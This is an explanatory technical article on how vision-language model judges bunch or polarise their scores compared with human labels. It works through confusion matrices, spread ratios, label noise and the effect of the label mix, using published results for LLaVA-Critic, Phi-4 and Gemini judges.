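# Central-tendency and score-polarisation biases in vision-language model judges

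## How a vision-language judge gives a score, and the two ways its scores can be distorted

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in images or video together with text and writes text in reply. Developers increasingly use these models as judges, showing them an item, such as a captioned photograph or a clip from a video generator, and asking for a rating. *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that supply reward signals for training video generators, rank competing outputs and decide which data to keep. Most judges rate on a short scale, often 1 to 5.

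An auditor checks a judge against human labels, where each label is the score one person gave to the same item, or the average of several people's scores. Judges can depart from these labels in two opposite ways. A judge with central tendency bunches its scores on one or two inner values, such as 3 or 4, more than the human labels do. A judge with score polarisation uses the lowest and highest scores more, and the inner scores less, than the human labels do. A judge that gives mostly 4s to a set of mostly good answers has neither bias if people gave mostly 4s too. Human labels also contain label noise, which is the part of a label that would change if another person, or the same person on another day, gave it.

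### From image to digit

In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) used a typical set-up and gave the same prompt to three judges. Each judge received an image through its vision input, along with text containing a user's question about the image, another model's answer, and a rubric describing what each score means. The scores were Poor (1), for an answer that fails to address the question, Fair (2), Average (3), Good (4) and Excellent (5). They asked the judge to analyse the image and the answer first, then end with a line containing "Score:" and one whole number.

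Other designs give the judge more inputs or reverse the scale. In *PROMETHEUS-VISION*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a judge that also receives a rubric written for each case and a reference answer that merits a 5. The video judges that Cao and colleagues tested rate the severity of physics errors from 0 to 5, so a high score means a bad video. An auditor has to know the scale's direction before comparing scores.

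The judge writes its score the way it writes all its text, one token (a short piece of text) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. At the place where the score belongs, the probabilities of "1", "2" and so on are the score-token probabilities. Suppose they are 0.05, 0.05, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.10 for the scores 1 to 5. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the judge writes 4, just as it would if "4" had a probability of 0.99. So if "4" is slightly ahead on a hundred quite different items, the judge gives them all a 4, even though its probabilities varied from item to item.

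Nothing in this procedure makes the judge use each digit as often as people do. The rubric describes each score in words but does not specify how many items should receive it. When an item gives the judge little information, its scores follow a default distribution, called the judge's score prior. This prior may come from instruction tuning, in which developers train a pretrained model on examples of instructions and good responses, which may include scored examples.

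Papers on judges often call their scale a Likert scale. Strictly, a Likert scale combines a person's answers to a set of statements, usually eight or more, each with graded options such as "disagree" to "agree". Many of the scales in these papers are instead a single ordinal rubric, whose levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (Shih, Wu and Chen, 2026) uses the name for a 0-to-5 rubric on which the step from 1 to 2 depends on how much of the answer is correct, while the step from 2 to 3 depends on the quality of the justification. Those steps need not be equally large. Means and standard deviations treat them as equal, which is convenient but can mislead when two judges differ by a few tenths of a point.

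### Three distortions of the same 100 items

In this invented example, people score 100 answers from 1 to 5, and three judges score the same answers. Each block in the histograms below stands for five answers.

| Score | People | Bunching judge | Polarised judge | Severe judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | ■■■■■ 25 | ■■■■ 20 |
| 2 | ■■■■ 20 | ■ 5 | ■ 5 | ■■■■■■ 30 |
| 3 | ■■■■■■ 30 | ■■■■■■■■■ 45 | ■■ 10 | ■■■■■■ 30 |
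| 4 | ■■■■■■ 30 | ■■■■■■■■■ 45 | ■■■ 15 | ■■■■ 20 |
| 5 | ■■■■ 20 | ■ 5 | ■■■■■■■■■ 45 | 0 |
| Mean | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.02 | 0.67 | 1.66 | 1.02 |
| Spread ratio | | 0.65 | 1.62 | 1.00 |

Each column shows an overall score distribution, which is the share of all items that receive each score, whatever their human label. The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the judge's scores divided by that of the human labels. It is below 1 when a judge bunches its scores and above 1 when a judge polarises them.

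The bunching judge, the polarised judge and the people all have a mean score of 3.5, so an auditor who compared only averages would pass both judges. But a developer who publishes only the answers that score 5 would publish 20 answers using the human labels, 5 using the bunching judge's scores and 45 using the polarised judge's. A developer who discards every answer that scores 2 or below would discard 20 using the human labels, 5 using the bunching judge's scores and 30 using the polarised judge's.

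The severe judge has a different fault. Severity shifts all scores down and leniency shifts them all up, without changing their spread. This judge scores every answer exactly one point lower than people did, so adding one point corrects all its scores. Adding a constant would not correct the scores of either of the other two judges. The correction works here because people gave no 1s. If they had, the severe judge could not have scored those answers any lower, and answers that people scored 1 and 2 would both have received a 1. On a short scale, strong severity therefore also narrows the spread.

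### The same habits in human raters

Psychologists described these biases in people long before vision-language judges existed. Hollingworth (1910), in *Central Tendency of Judgment*, applied the phrase to estimates of physical magnitudes, which drift towards the middle of the range a person has met. Later researchers explain this effect in Bayesian terms. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, trace the vocabulary for similar patterns in workplace ratings. Kingsbury wrote in 1922 of raters who fear making distinctions, Kneeland apparently coined "lenient" in 1929 for raters who stay well above the midpoint, and Ford added "severe" in 1931. Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles and found that researchers used the same label for different statistics. The most common test of leniency compared a rater's mean with the midpoint of the scale. That test assumes that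 the average worker deserves a middling score, but employers spend money on selection and training so that the average worker will be better than that. The same objection applies to a judge whose mean is 4 on a set of good answers, which is why judges are compared with human labels rather than with the middle of the scale.

Score polarisation most closely resembles extreme response style in survey research, where people rate their own attitudes and no outside answer exists to check the ratings against. *Mixture Random-Effect IRT Models for Controlling Extreme Response Style on Rating Scales* defines this style as a systematic tendency to select the end points of a scale. *Modified Logistic Regression Approaches to Eliminating the Impact of Response Styles* describes the opposite, mild response style, as avoiding both ends. Survey researchers treat these styles as traits of the person. According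 to *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?*, they are stable over time and across questionnaires on different subjects, and they inflate or deflate means and variances. An auditor has to test whether a judge's habit is equally stable across prompts and tasks.

### When the "centre" is 4

The midpoint of a 1-to-5 scale is 3, but the term "central tendency" often covers bunching on 4 as well. Kumar and colleagues use it for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, whose scores cluster at 4 whatever the human label. Saal and colleagues, however, advise keeping "central tendency" for ratings clustered around the midpoint and using "restriction of range" for clustering anywhere on the scale. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that an early Gemini model gave scores around 4 and seldom a 1 or 2, and saw a similar pattern in LLaVA and CogVLM. They called this "High-Score"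 bias.

The broader use of "central tendency" has some merit. In the benchmark that Kumar and colleagues used, 4 is the most common human label, so a judge that gives mostly 4s is favouring the typical score. Saal and colleagues also point out that bunched ratings do the same practical harm wherever they fall on the scale, because they no longer distinguish good from bad. But the broader use can hide the leniency that may come with bunching on 4. If the human labels average 3.5 and a judge gives 4 to everything, its mean is half a point too high and its spread is zero. Reporting the mean next to the spread ratio shows the two faults separately.

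### Severity in real judges

Shih and colleagues report a case that at first looks like pure severity. Their judge, Gemini-3-pro, and three people scored the answers of three models on 280 text, audio, image and video tasks. The judge typically scored 0.1 to 0.3 points below the human average but ranked the models in the same order. Shih and colleagues attribute the gap to the judge's stricter penalty for answers with unsound justifications.

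The order did survive: within each of the four kinds of task, the judge ranked the three models as the people did. The downward shift is less uniform than the description suggests. Subtracting the average of the three people from the judge's average gives these differences:

| Task | Gemini-2.5 | Phi-4 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | +0.10 | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| Audio | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
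| Video | +0.54 | −0.17 | −0.05 |
| Image | +0.19 | +0.02 | −0.37 |

The judge was severe on every kind of task for Qwen-2.5, by 0.20 points on average. It was lenient on every kind for Gemini-2.5, and the differences nearly cancel over all twelve cells. Only part of the data therefore shows severity without a change of order. Overall, the judge raised the strongest model's scores and mostly lowered the others'. This may be because the judge and the favoured model belong to the same family. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges preferred the outputs of their own family, but Shih and colleagues did not test this explanation. Averages for whole models also cannot show how the judge ordered individual answers.

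*Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?* (2025) reports that some video judges gave high scores to every candidate model on every visual dimension. One of them, LLaMA-VID, typically gave scores above 3.70. A debate among language-model agents with access to reference responses produced the lowest scores. This gap makes it likely that the video judges' scores are inflated, but both kinds of judge are automatic, so only human labels can show how much of the gap is due to leniency.

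How high or low a judge scores overall also does little to predict how well it ranks. Cao and colleagues split 16 video judges at the median by how severely the judges rated errors, and the two halves agreed with human rankings almost equally well.

### The confusion matrix

Histograms have a blind spot. A judge could hand out scores at random in exactly the proportions that people use, and its histogram would look perfect. To see which items received which scores, an auditor builds a confusion matrix, a table with human labels as rows and judge scores as columns. Here is an invented one for 100 answers on a three-point scale:

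| Human label | Judge gives 1 | Judge gives 2 | Judge gives 3 | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 11 | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| 3 | 0 | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| All | 13 | 69 | 18 | 100 |

The judge and the people agree on the 60 answers along the diagonal from top left to bottom right (8 + 40 + 12). The bottom row is the judge's overall score distribution. The judge gave the middle score, 2, to 69 answers, while people gave it to 50, which is central tendency. The rows show that people scored 11 of those 69 answers 1 and 18 of them 3.

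Because the rows hold different numbers of answers, researchers usually row-normalise the matrix, which means that they turn each row into percentages that add up to 100%:

| Human label | Judge gives 1 | Judge gives 2 | Judge gives 3 | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 55% | 5% | 1.65 |
| 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0% | 60% | 40% | 2.40 |

The last column leads to another measure, the slope, which is how much the judge's average score rises when the human label rises by one point. Here the average rises by 0.35 from the first row to the second and by 0.40 from the second to the third, and a straight line fitted to all 100 answers has a slope of 0.38. A judge would have a slope of 1 if it matched every label, or if it scored every answer too low by the same amount. A judge that scored at random would have a slope near 0, whatever its spread ratio.

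Row-normalising also removes the row sizes, which are needed to recover the overall score distribution. The plain average of the three percentages under "Judge gives 2" is 65%, but the true share is 69%, because the largest row also has the most 2s. Kumar and colleagues published row-normalised matrices for their three judges, along with the number of answers at each human label, so readers can calculate the overall distributions.

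## Collecting human labels and judge scores that can reveal the bias

To fill in a confusion matrix, an auditor has to choose the items, find people to label them, write the judge's prompt and turn the judge's text into a number. Any of these steps can hide a scoring bias or make one appear where there is none. Kumar and colleagues followed these steps on two benchmarks, where the scores of one judge, LLaVA-Critic-7B, had linear correlations of 0.40 and 0.91 with the human labels. They attribute the higher correlation to the second benchmark's cleaner labels and better-defined task, but their published figures only partly support that explanation.

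### Choosing the items

The items should resemble those the judge will rate in use, and some must be bad. If nearly all are good, an auditor cannot tell a judge that gives everything a 4 from one that gives 4s because the answers deserve them.

For the first benchmark, MLLM-as-a-Judge, Chen and colleagues drew about 300 images at random from each of 14 existing datasets, which include charts, mathematics, infographics, web pages, photographs and AI-generated pictures. Six vision-language models, including GPT-4V and Gemini, wrote about 17,000 answers to questions about these images, and the team set aside 5,883 for scoring. Kumar and colleagues dropped items with missing images or malformed scores, which left 5,717 answers, with 258 to 790 in each of the 14 task categories.

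Chen and colleagues also removed very short answers, and refusals by GPT-4V and Gemini. This filter is sensible, but people would probably have given many of those answers a 1, so it leaves fewer answers in the bottom row of the matrix.

The second benchmark, Polaris, contains image captions that Wada, Kaneda and colleagues (2024), in *Polos*, collected from ten captioning models. They included old models so that the quality would vary, which is an easy way to get bad captions that are still real model outputs. Kumar and colleagues used the 8,726 captions in the Polaris test set.

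### How many people label each item

Six of the benchmark's authors labelled the answers in MLLM-as-a-Judge, with one annotator scoring each answer. Collecting one label per item takes less work, but an auditor then can't measure label noise, which also lowers the slope. A second label on a few hundred items would be enough to estimate the noise.

For Polaris, Wada and colleagues hired 550 people through a crowdsourcing service to score captions on a five-point scale for fluency, relevance and descriptiveness. They excluded raters who answered extremely fast or always gave the same value. The second rule removes the most extreme cases of central tendency, so Polaris is a poor source for estimating how common it is among human raters.

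Wada and colleagues report an average of eight raters per caption. Kumar and colleagues rounded the average rating back to a whole number, so an average from 1.0 up to 1.5 became a 1, an average from 1.5 up to 2.5 became a 2, and so on.

Averaged labels have a narrower spread than single labels. A single label reflects the quality of the item plus one person's quirks and slips, and in an average of several people the quirks partly cancel. If the raters' deviations are independent, the variances are:

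- single label: item variance + rater variance
- average of *k* labels: item variance + rater variance / *k*

Suppose the item variance is 1.0 and the rater variance is 0.6. The standard deviation is then 1.26 for single labels and 1.04 for averages of eight labels. A judge whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.04 gets a spread ratio of 0.82 against the single labels and 1.00 against the averages. An auditor using single labels would suspect central tendency, while one using averages would see nothing wrong with the same scores.

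Rounding averaged labels strengthens the effect at the ends of the scale. An average can reach 4.5 only if at least half the raters give a 5, so the rounded averages contain few 5s, and a judge that uses 5 as often as a single person does will look polarised. Single labels are the right comparison for testing whether the judge scores like one person, and averages for testing whether it recovers the consensus. In both cases, the number of raters should be reported with the spread ratio.

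*Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) audits Polaris and counts 26,122 ratings for its 8,726 test captions, an average of 3.0 per caption rather than eight. About 63% of the captions have only one rating, and 99.7% of those ratings are the lowest score. The remaining captions have between six and seven ratings each on average, or about 20,600 in total. The supplement to *Polos* (2024) criticises an older caption dataset, Composite, because a single annotator determined each score, an objection that also applies to most of the Polaris test set.

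Collecting several ratings per caption does not remove every mistake, either. The supplement examines 100 captions for which the automatic metric trained on Polaris differed from the human score by at least one point, and attributes 9 of these differences to wrong human ratings.

An auditor of caption judges can also use the VICR dataset. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) describes it as having 68,217 ratings of 15,646 captions, with a more even spread over quality levels and better agreement between raters than the older Flickr8K-Expert set.

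### The mix of labels

In MLLM-as-a-Judge, about 54% of the labels are 4 or 5 and only 11% are 1. An auditor can keep a label distribution like this or change it.

A natural sample contains items in the same proportions as the judge's real workload. It shows how often the judge will be wrong in use and what its overall score distribution will look like. A balanced sample has the same number of items at every human label, which makes it possible to measure, with equal precision, how the judge scores bad, middling and excellent items. The accuracy, correlation and spread ratio computed on a balanced sample apply to that even mix of labels, which may not occur in any real workload.

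The row percentages carry over from one kind of sample to the other, provided the items in each row are a random draw from all items with that label. An auditor can therefore measure the rows on a balanced sample and weight them by the label shares expected in use. Balancing a sample with single, noisy labels and then treating those same labels as the truth can distort the results. Some items are labelled 5 only because one rater was generous, and if 5s are rare, balancing brings in more of these items. It is safer to select items using one person's labels and compare the judge's scores with another person's labels.

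The share of lowest scores in Polaris also depends on whether one counts ratings or captions. By the audit's figures, it is 24% by rating but above 60% by caption, because captions with many ratings seldom receive a 1. Wada and colleagues evaluated their metric on individual ratings, while Kumar and colleagues evaluated judges on captions, so their results come from very different mixes of the same data.

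### Prompting the judges and reading their scores

Kumar and colleagues gave three judges the same prompt, so differences between the judges cannot come from its wording. LLaVA-Critic-7B is an open model with 7 billion parameters, trained specifically to evaluate other models' outputs. Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B is a general model that writes long chains of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a closed Google model, which the team accessed through an online interface. Chen and colleagues had less control over wording. LLaVA and CogVLM could not follow the instruction to analyse first and then score, so the team asked those two models for a score alone.

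The judge's rubric should also match the question that people answered. The prompt for MLLM-as-a-Judge closely follows the original, but the Polaris prompt is a looser match. Its five levels, again from Poor to Excellent, describe how accurately and completely the caption covers the image but omit fluency, which the human raters had to consider. A clumsy but accurate caption could then get a higher score from the judge than from people, and this would appear in the matrix as leniency.

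Kumar and colleagues used greedy decoding for all three judges, which removes random sampling variation from the scores. Chen and colleagues sampled with more randomness and repeated the scoring six times. GPT-4V gave the same score in more than half of the runs for 61% of the items, and Gemini did so for only 5%.

The next step is to find the score in the judge's text, which may contain other digits, as in "Step 2" or "5 charts". Kumar and colleagues used three rules in order:

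1. Look for "Score:" and take the first digit from 1 to 5 after it. This worked for at least 95% of the outputs of LLaVA-Critic and Gemini.
2. Failing that, look for the word "score" or "rating" with such a digit close behind it.
3. Failing that, search backwards from the end and take the last digit from 1 to 5. About 1% of Phi-4's outputs needed this rule.

The third rule is the riskiest because it would record a 5 if a judge ended with "I would give this 4 out of 5", and enough such errors would look like score polarisation. The team checked 100 outputs per judge by hand and found no errors. That result is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, which would matter little in a large cell but could account for most of a cell that holds 2% of its row.

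Missing scores should also be counted. Chen and colleagues obtained scores from GPT-4V for 97% of their 5,883 items and from Gemini for 91%, partly because Gemini refused to process the AI-generated pictures. A matrix built only from the scored items describes a different, possibly easier, set of items.

### How many items each row needs

The precision of each row in a row-normalised matrix depends on the number of items in that row. If a cell shows 30% and its row has 50 items, the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 44% by Wilson's method, which works well for small samples. With 200 items it runs from 24% to 37%, and with 500 from 26% to 34%. Fifty items per row are enough to notice that a judge gives a 4 to most bad answers, but too few to tell whether one judge does so more often than another unless the difference is large.

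Natural samples fill the rows unevenly. In MLLM-as-a-Judge, 11% of answers have label 1. At that rate, an auditor needs about 450 items to get 50 in the bottom row and nearly 4,500 to get 500. The full benchmark has 641 answers in that row, which is plenty. A single task category of 400 answers would have about 45, so the bottom row of a separate matrix for each category would be unreliable.

These intervals also assume that the items are independent. The Polaris test set has 2,738 images with about three captions each, and a judge that misreads an image may misjudge all of its captions. An auditor can allow for this by resampling images, each with all its captions, rather than single captions when calculating the interval.

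### Why LLaVA-Critic does so much better on Polaris

Kumar and colleagues used conformal prediction to measure how far a judge's score can be trusted. This method learns from labelled items how wide a range around the score must be to contain the human label in, say, 90% of cases. For LLaVA-Critic the range was 3.05 points wide on MLLM-as-a-Judge and 0.68 points wide on Polaris. They conclude that the task and the quality of the labels determine the width, and describe the Polaris labels as averaged, less noisy and "more balanced".

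This is LLaVA-Critic's row-normalised matrix on Polaris:

| Human label | Judge gives 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 74.2% | 12.9% | 5.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 18.6% | 13.4% | 32.1% | 30.8% | 5.2% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 4.0% | 14.6% | 64.2% | 15.6% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 2.0% | 5.6% | 63.9% | 27.8% |

The judge matched the human label exactly on 80.9% of all captions. Only the first row has a diagonal cell above that figure, so the first row must hold a large part of the data. Let *s* be the share of captions with human label 1. The other captions contribute the most matches if all of them have label 4, where the judge is right 64.2% of the time. Therefore:

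0.996*s* + 0.642(1 − *s*) ≥ 0.809

*s* ≥ (0.809 − 0.642) / (0.996 − 0.642) = 0.167 / 0.354 ≈ 0.47

At least about 47% of the Polaris captions have human label 1. The true share is probably higher, because some captions have labels 2, 3 and 5. A mix of 63.5% 1s, 2% 2s, 12% 3s, 20% 4s and 2.5% 5s reproduces the published accuracy, average error and correlation almost exactly, and it agrees with the audit's count of captions with a single, lowest rating. The Polaris labels are thus much less balanced than the MLLM-as-a-Judge labels, where the most common label covers 31% of the items. Under this mix, label 2 would have only about 175 captions, so the 74.2% in that row has an interval from 67% to 80%.

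To see how much the mix matters, one can keep LLaVA-Critic's rows from each benchmark and change only the label shares:

| Label mix | Polaris rows: exact matches | Polaris rows: correlation | MLLM-as-a-Judge rows: exact matches | MLLM-as-a-Judge rows: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris (estimated) | 81% | 0.90 | 32% | 0.41 |
| MLLM-as-a-Judge | 46% | 0.78 | 32% | 0.40 |
| Equal shares | 47% | 0.82 | 30% | 0.43 |

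If the Polaris captions had the label mix of MLLM-as-a-Judge, LLaVA-Critic's exact accuracy on them would drop from 81% to 46%, which would close most of the gap between the two datasets. Its correlation would drop only from 0.90 to 0.78. Giving MLLM-as-a-Judge the Polaris mix would hardly change either figure. The label mix therefore explains much of the gap in accuracy but at most about a quarter of the gap in correlation. The rest comes from differences within the rows, especially the first, where LLaVA-Critic is almost always right on Polaris but only a third of the time on MLLM-as-a-Judge.

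The first row is near-perfect probably because its captions are so plainly wrong that one person and a trained judge both detect the errors. Averaging cannot be the reason, because nearly all of these captions appear to have a single rating.

Without label 1, the correlation falls to about 0.56 on Polaris and 0.30 on MLLM-as-a-Judge. The label-quality explanation has better support here, since most of the remaining Polaris captions have several ratings each. The judge also does better on Polaris even though its labels have a narrower spread, which tends to lower a correlation. But the task and the prompt also differ between the benchmarks, and either could explain the higher correlation.

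Label quality alone is a weaker explanation for Phi-4's results. Its correlation was 0.30 on MLLM-as-a-Judge but only 0.13 on a subset of 924 Polaris captions, although cleaner labels should have helped it too. With reasoning switched off, Phi-4 scored all 8,726 captions and matched the human label on 20.0% of them. At least 47% of the captions have label 1, so Phi-4 gave a 1 to at most about 42% of those. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference between the two judges to LLaVA-Critic's specialised training, which is consistent with these figures.

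Polaris stores every rating separately, so a direct test would need no new labels. For captions with several ratings, one could replace each average with a single random rating and recalculate LLaVA-Critic's correlation. If the correlation fell from about 0.56 to near 0.30, label noise could account for the gap that remains without label 1. If it hardly changed, the task or the prompt would be the likelier cause.

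## Reading the confusion matrix: three judges on the same items

Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on MLLM-as-a-Judge with the same prompt and the same human labels, so any difference between the row-normalised matrices below comes from the judges. The last column gives the number of answers at each human label. The counts total 5,716, one short of the full set, which doesn't affect the percentages.

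LLaVA-Critic-7B:

| Human label | Judge gives 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.6% | 12.9% | 17.0% | 23.4% | 14.0% | 641 |
| 2 | 17.0% | 11.7% | 21.9% | 32.2% | 17.1% | 707 |
| 3 | 5.2% | 7.0% | 18.6% | 42.0% | 27.2% | 1,263 |
| 4 | 3.3% | 3.6% | 13.4% | 38.9% | 40.8% | 1,791 |
| 5 | 1.9% | 2.2% | 10.7% | 38.4% | 46.7% | 1,314 |

Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B:

| Human label | Judge gives 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Answers |
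|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.6% | 18.1% | 13.8% | 33.6% | 13.0% | 641 |
| 2 | 12.8% | 18.4% | 21.5% | 37.9% | 9.4% | 707 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 13.3% | 28.1% | 44.5% | 7.7% | 1,263 |
| 4 | 2.4% | 10.2% | 19.5% | 56.2% | 11.8% | 1,791 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 4.6% | 11.4% | 56.9% | 24.6% | 1,314 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Human label | Judge gives 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.7% | 15.5% | 6.4% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 641 |
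| 2 | 38.7% | 24.7% | 9.3% | 9.9% | 17.5% | 707 |
| 3 | 17.6% | 21.3% | 12.0% | 18.8% | 30.2% | 1,263 |
| 4 | 10.4% | 13.7% | 9.0% | 15.0% | 52.0% | 1,791 |
| 5 | 7.9% | 10.3% | 6.7% | 11.4% | 63.7% | 1,314 |

### Rows, columns and the diagonal

Phi-4's most common score is 4 in every row. It gives a 4 to 33.6% of the answers that people scored 1 and to 56.9% of those they scored 5. Its scores still carry some information about quality, since it gives a 1 to 21.6% of the worst answers and to only 2.5% of the best.

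Gemini's row for the 1,263 answers that people scored 3 is the oddest of the fifteen. Gemini gave 17.6% of these answers a 1 and 30.2% a 5, so 47.8% were at the two ends of the scale, compared with 14.1% for Phi-4 and 32.4% for LLaVA-Critic. Gemini gave a 3 to only 12.0%.

LLaVA-Critic spreads the worst answers across the whole scale, giving each score to at least 12.9% of them. It also tends to score higher than people do. Of the answers that people scored 3, it gave 69.2% a higher score and 12.2% a lower one. Some of the spread in all three matrices comes from label noise, because each answer has only one human label.

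Reading down a column shows how often the judge gives that score as the answers get better. For a useful judge, the column for 5 rises steeply from top to bottom and the column for 1 falls steeply. Gemini's column for 1 drops from 61.7% to 7.9%. Phi-4's column for 4 rises from 33.6% to 56.9% but is flat over the last two rows, so a 4 from Phi-4 doesn't help distinguish good answers from excellent ones.

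Someone who uses the judge has a different question, because they see the judge's score and want to know what people would have said. The percentages in a row-normalised column can't answer it directly. They have to be turned back into numbers of answers and then divided by the column total:

| Answers | People gave 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 11% | 12% | 22% | 31% | 23% |
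| Phi-4 gave 4 | 8% | 10% | 20% | 36% | 27% |
| LLaVA-Critic gave 5 | 5% | 6% | 18% | 38% | 32% |
| Gemini gave 5 | 3% | 5% | 16% | 40% | 36% |
| Gemini gave 1 | 33% | 23% | 19% | 16% | 9% |

A 4 from Phi-4 is barely informative, because the human scores for those answers are distributed much like the scores for the whole benchmark. A 1 from Gemini is more informative, since it triples the chance that a person gave the answer a 1. But people gave a 4 or 5 to about a quarter of the answers that Gemini scored 1, so a developer who deleted all of them would lose many good answers.

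Exact matches lie on the diagonal. Phi-4's diagonal peaks at label 4, Gemini's peaks at the two ends, and LLaVA-Critic's rises from 11.7% at label 2 to 46.7% at label 5. A high diagonal cell is not in itself a sign of skill, so it needs to be compared with the cells above and below it. For example, Phi-4 matches 56.2% of the human 4s, but it also gives a 4 to 56.9% of the human 5s.

### From the rows to the overall score distributions

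To get a judge's overall score distribution, multiply each percentage in a column by the number of answers in its row, add up the results and divide by the total number of answers. For Phi-4's 4s:

- human label 1: 0.336 × 641 = 215
- human label 2: 0.379 × 707 = 268
- human label 3: 0.445 × 1,263 = 562
- human label 4: 0.562 × 1,791 = 1,007
- human label 5: 0.569 × 1,314 = 748

The sum is 2,800, and 2,800 / 5,716 is 49%. The same calculation for every column gives:

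| Score | People | LLaVA-Critic | Phi-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% | 8.4% | 6.7% | 20.7% |
| 2 | 12.4% | 6.1% | 11.5% | 16.2% |
| 3 | 22.1% | 15.4% | 19.1% | 8.9% |
| 4 | 31.3% | 36.9% | 49.0% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 23.0% | 33.2% | 13.7% | 41.0% |
| 1 or 5 | 34.2% | 41.6% | 20.4% | 61.7% |
| Mean | 3.43 | 3.81 | 3.51 | 3.38 |
| Standard deviation | 1.27 | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.62 |
| Spread ratio | | 0.94 | 0.84 | 1.27 |

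Subtracting the human mean from each judge's mean gives +0.38, +0.09 and −0.05. These differences agree to within 0.01 with the mean errors that Kumar and colleagues calculated from the individual scores, which are +0.38, +0.08 and −0.05.

Phi-4 shows a central-tendency bias around 4. It gives a 4 to 49% of the answers, while people do so for 31%, and it gives fewer 1s and 5s than people do. Its mean score is close to the human mean, so leniency is not the main problem. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from instruction tuning.

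Gemini's scores are polarised, with nearly twice as many 1s and 5s as people gave. It underused 3 and 4, which together make up 22% of its scores but 53% of the human labels. Kumar and colleagues describe it as making little use of the middle scores 2 and 3, but this is true only of 3, since Gemini gave more 2s than people did.

LLaVA-Critic shows why the combined share of 1s and 5s is a poor test for polarisation. Its share is 42%, compared with 34% for people, but the excess is all 5s, and it gave fewer 1s than people did. Its spread ratio is near 1 and its mean is 0.38 points too high, so it is mainly lenient. This leniency varies widely between datasets, with a mean error close to zero on COCO and MM-Vet, two sets of questions about general images, and +1.23 on the AI-generated pictures of DiffusionDB.

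### What accuracy and correlation say about the same judges

Most papers on judges report accuracy or correlation rather than a confusion matrix. The table below gives Kumar and colleagues' figures for the three judges, with two additions calculated from the matrices. The "Shuffled" column shows the exact matches expected if a judge's scores were randomly reassigned among the answers. The last row is an imaginary judge that gives every answer a 4.

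| Judge | Exact matches | Shuffled | Within one point | Mean absolute error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic | 32.2% | 24% | 75.1% | 1.03 | 0.40 |
| Phi-4 | 34.2% | 25% | 76.1% | 1.01 | 0.30 |
| Gemini | 32.1% | 20% | 70.3% | 1.12 | 0.46 |
| Always 4 | 31.3% | 31% | 76.4% | 1.03 | none |

The judges' exact accuracies differ by about two percentage points, but their matches with human scores are concentrated in different parts of the diagonal. About half of Phi-4's matches are answers that people scored 4, while two thirds of Gemini's are answers that people scored 1 or 5.

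Kumar and colleagues conclude that Phi-4 is the more precise judge in absolute terms because it has the highest accuracy and the smallest average error. There is reason to doubt this, because the imaginary judge, which gives every answer a 4 without looking at it, does well on the same measures. Its exact accuracy is within three percentage points of Phi-4's, more of its scores fall within one point of the label than those of any of the three real judges, and its average error is smaller than Gemini's. The most common label on this benchmark is 4, followed by 3 and 5, so a judge can get most of the credit on these measures by habitually giving a 4.

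Gemini's scores match the human labels exactly about 12 percentage points more often than the same scores do when shuffled. The gain is about 9 points for Phi-4 and about 8 for LLaVA-Critic. Phi-4 has the highest exact accuracy of the three on this benchmark, but Gemini would lead on a sample with equal numbers of answers at every human label. Exact accuracy would then be the plain average of the diagonal cells, which is 35% for Gemini and 30% for each of the others.

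Correlation puts the polarised judge first, which looks strange until one sees what goes into it. For a straight-line fit,

correlation = slope / spread ratio

The slopes, calculated from the matrices, are 0.58 for Gemini, 0.38 for LLaVA-Critic and 0.26 for Phi-4. Dividing them by the spread ratios of 1.27, 0.94 and 0.84 gives the correlations, 0.46, 0.40 and 0.30. Gemini's scores are exaggerated, but mostly in the right direction, and its average score rises more than twice as fast with the human label as Phi-4's does. Its wide spread lowers its correlation somewhat, but that correlation is still the highest of the three.

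The formula also explains why a judge's scores can correlate highly with human scores and still be badly wrong. Adding a constant to all of the judge's scores changes neither the slope nor the spread ratio, and stretching the scores multiplies both by the same factor, so the correlation stays the same in either case. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) gives an example from text-only essay grading on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Twelve judges had correlations with human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it. *GUI-GenBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate images of computer interfaces, reports correlations between judge and human scores of at least 0.96 for each of five generators, but warns that this does not establish agreement on the absolute scores.

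### Common misreadings

The easiest mistake is to average a column without weighting the rows. This gives 27% instead of 21% for Gemini's 1s, and 35% instead of 41% for its 5s. Gemini still looks polarised with the wrong figures, but they understate how much more often it gives 5s than 1s.

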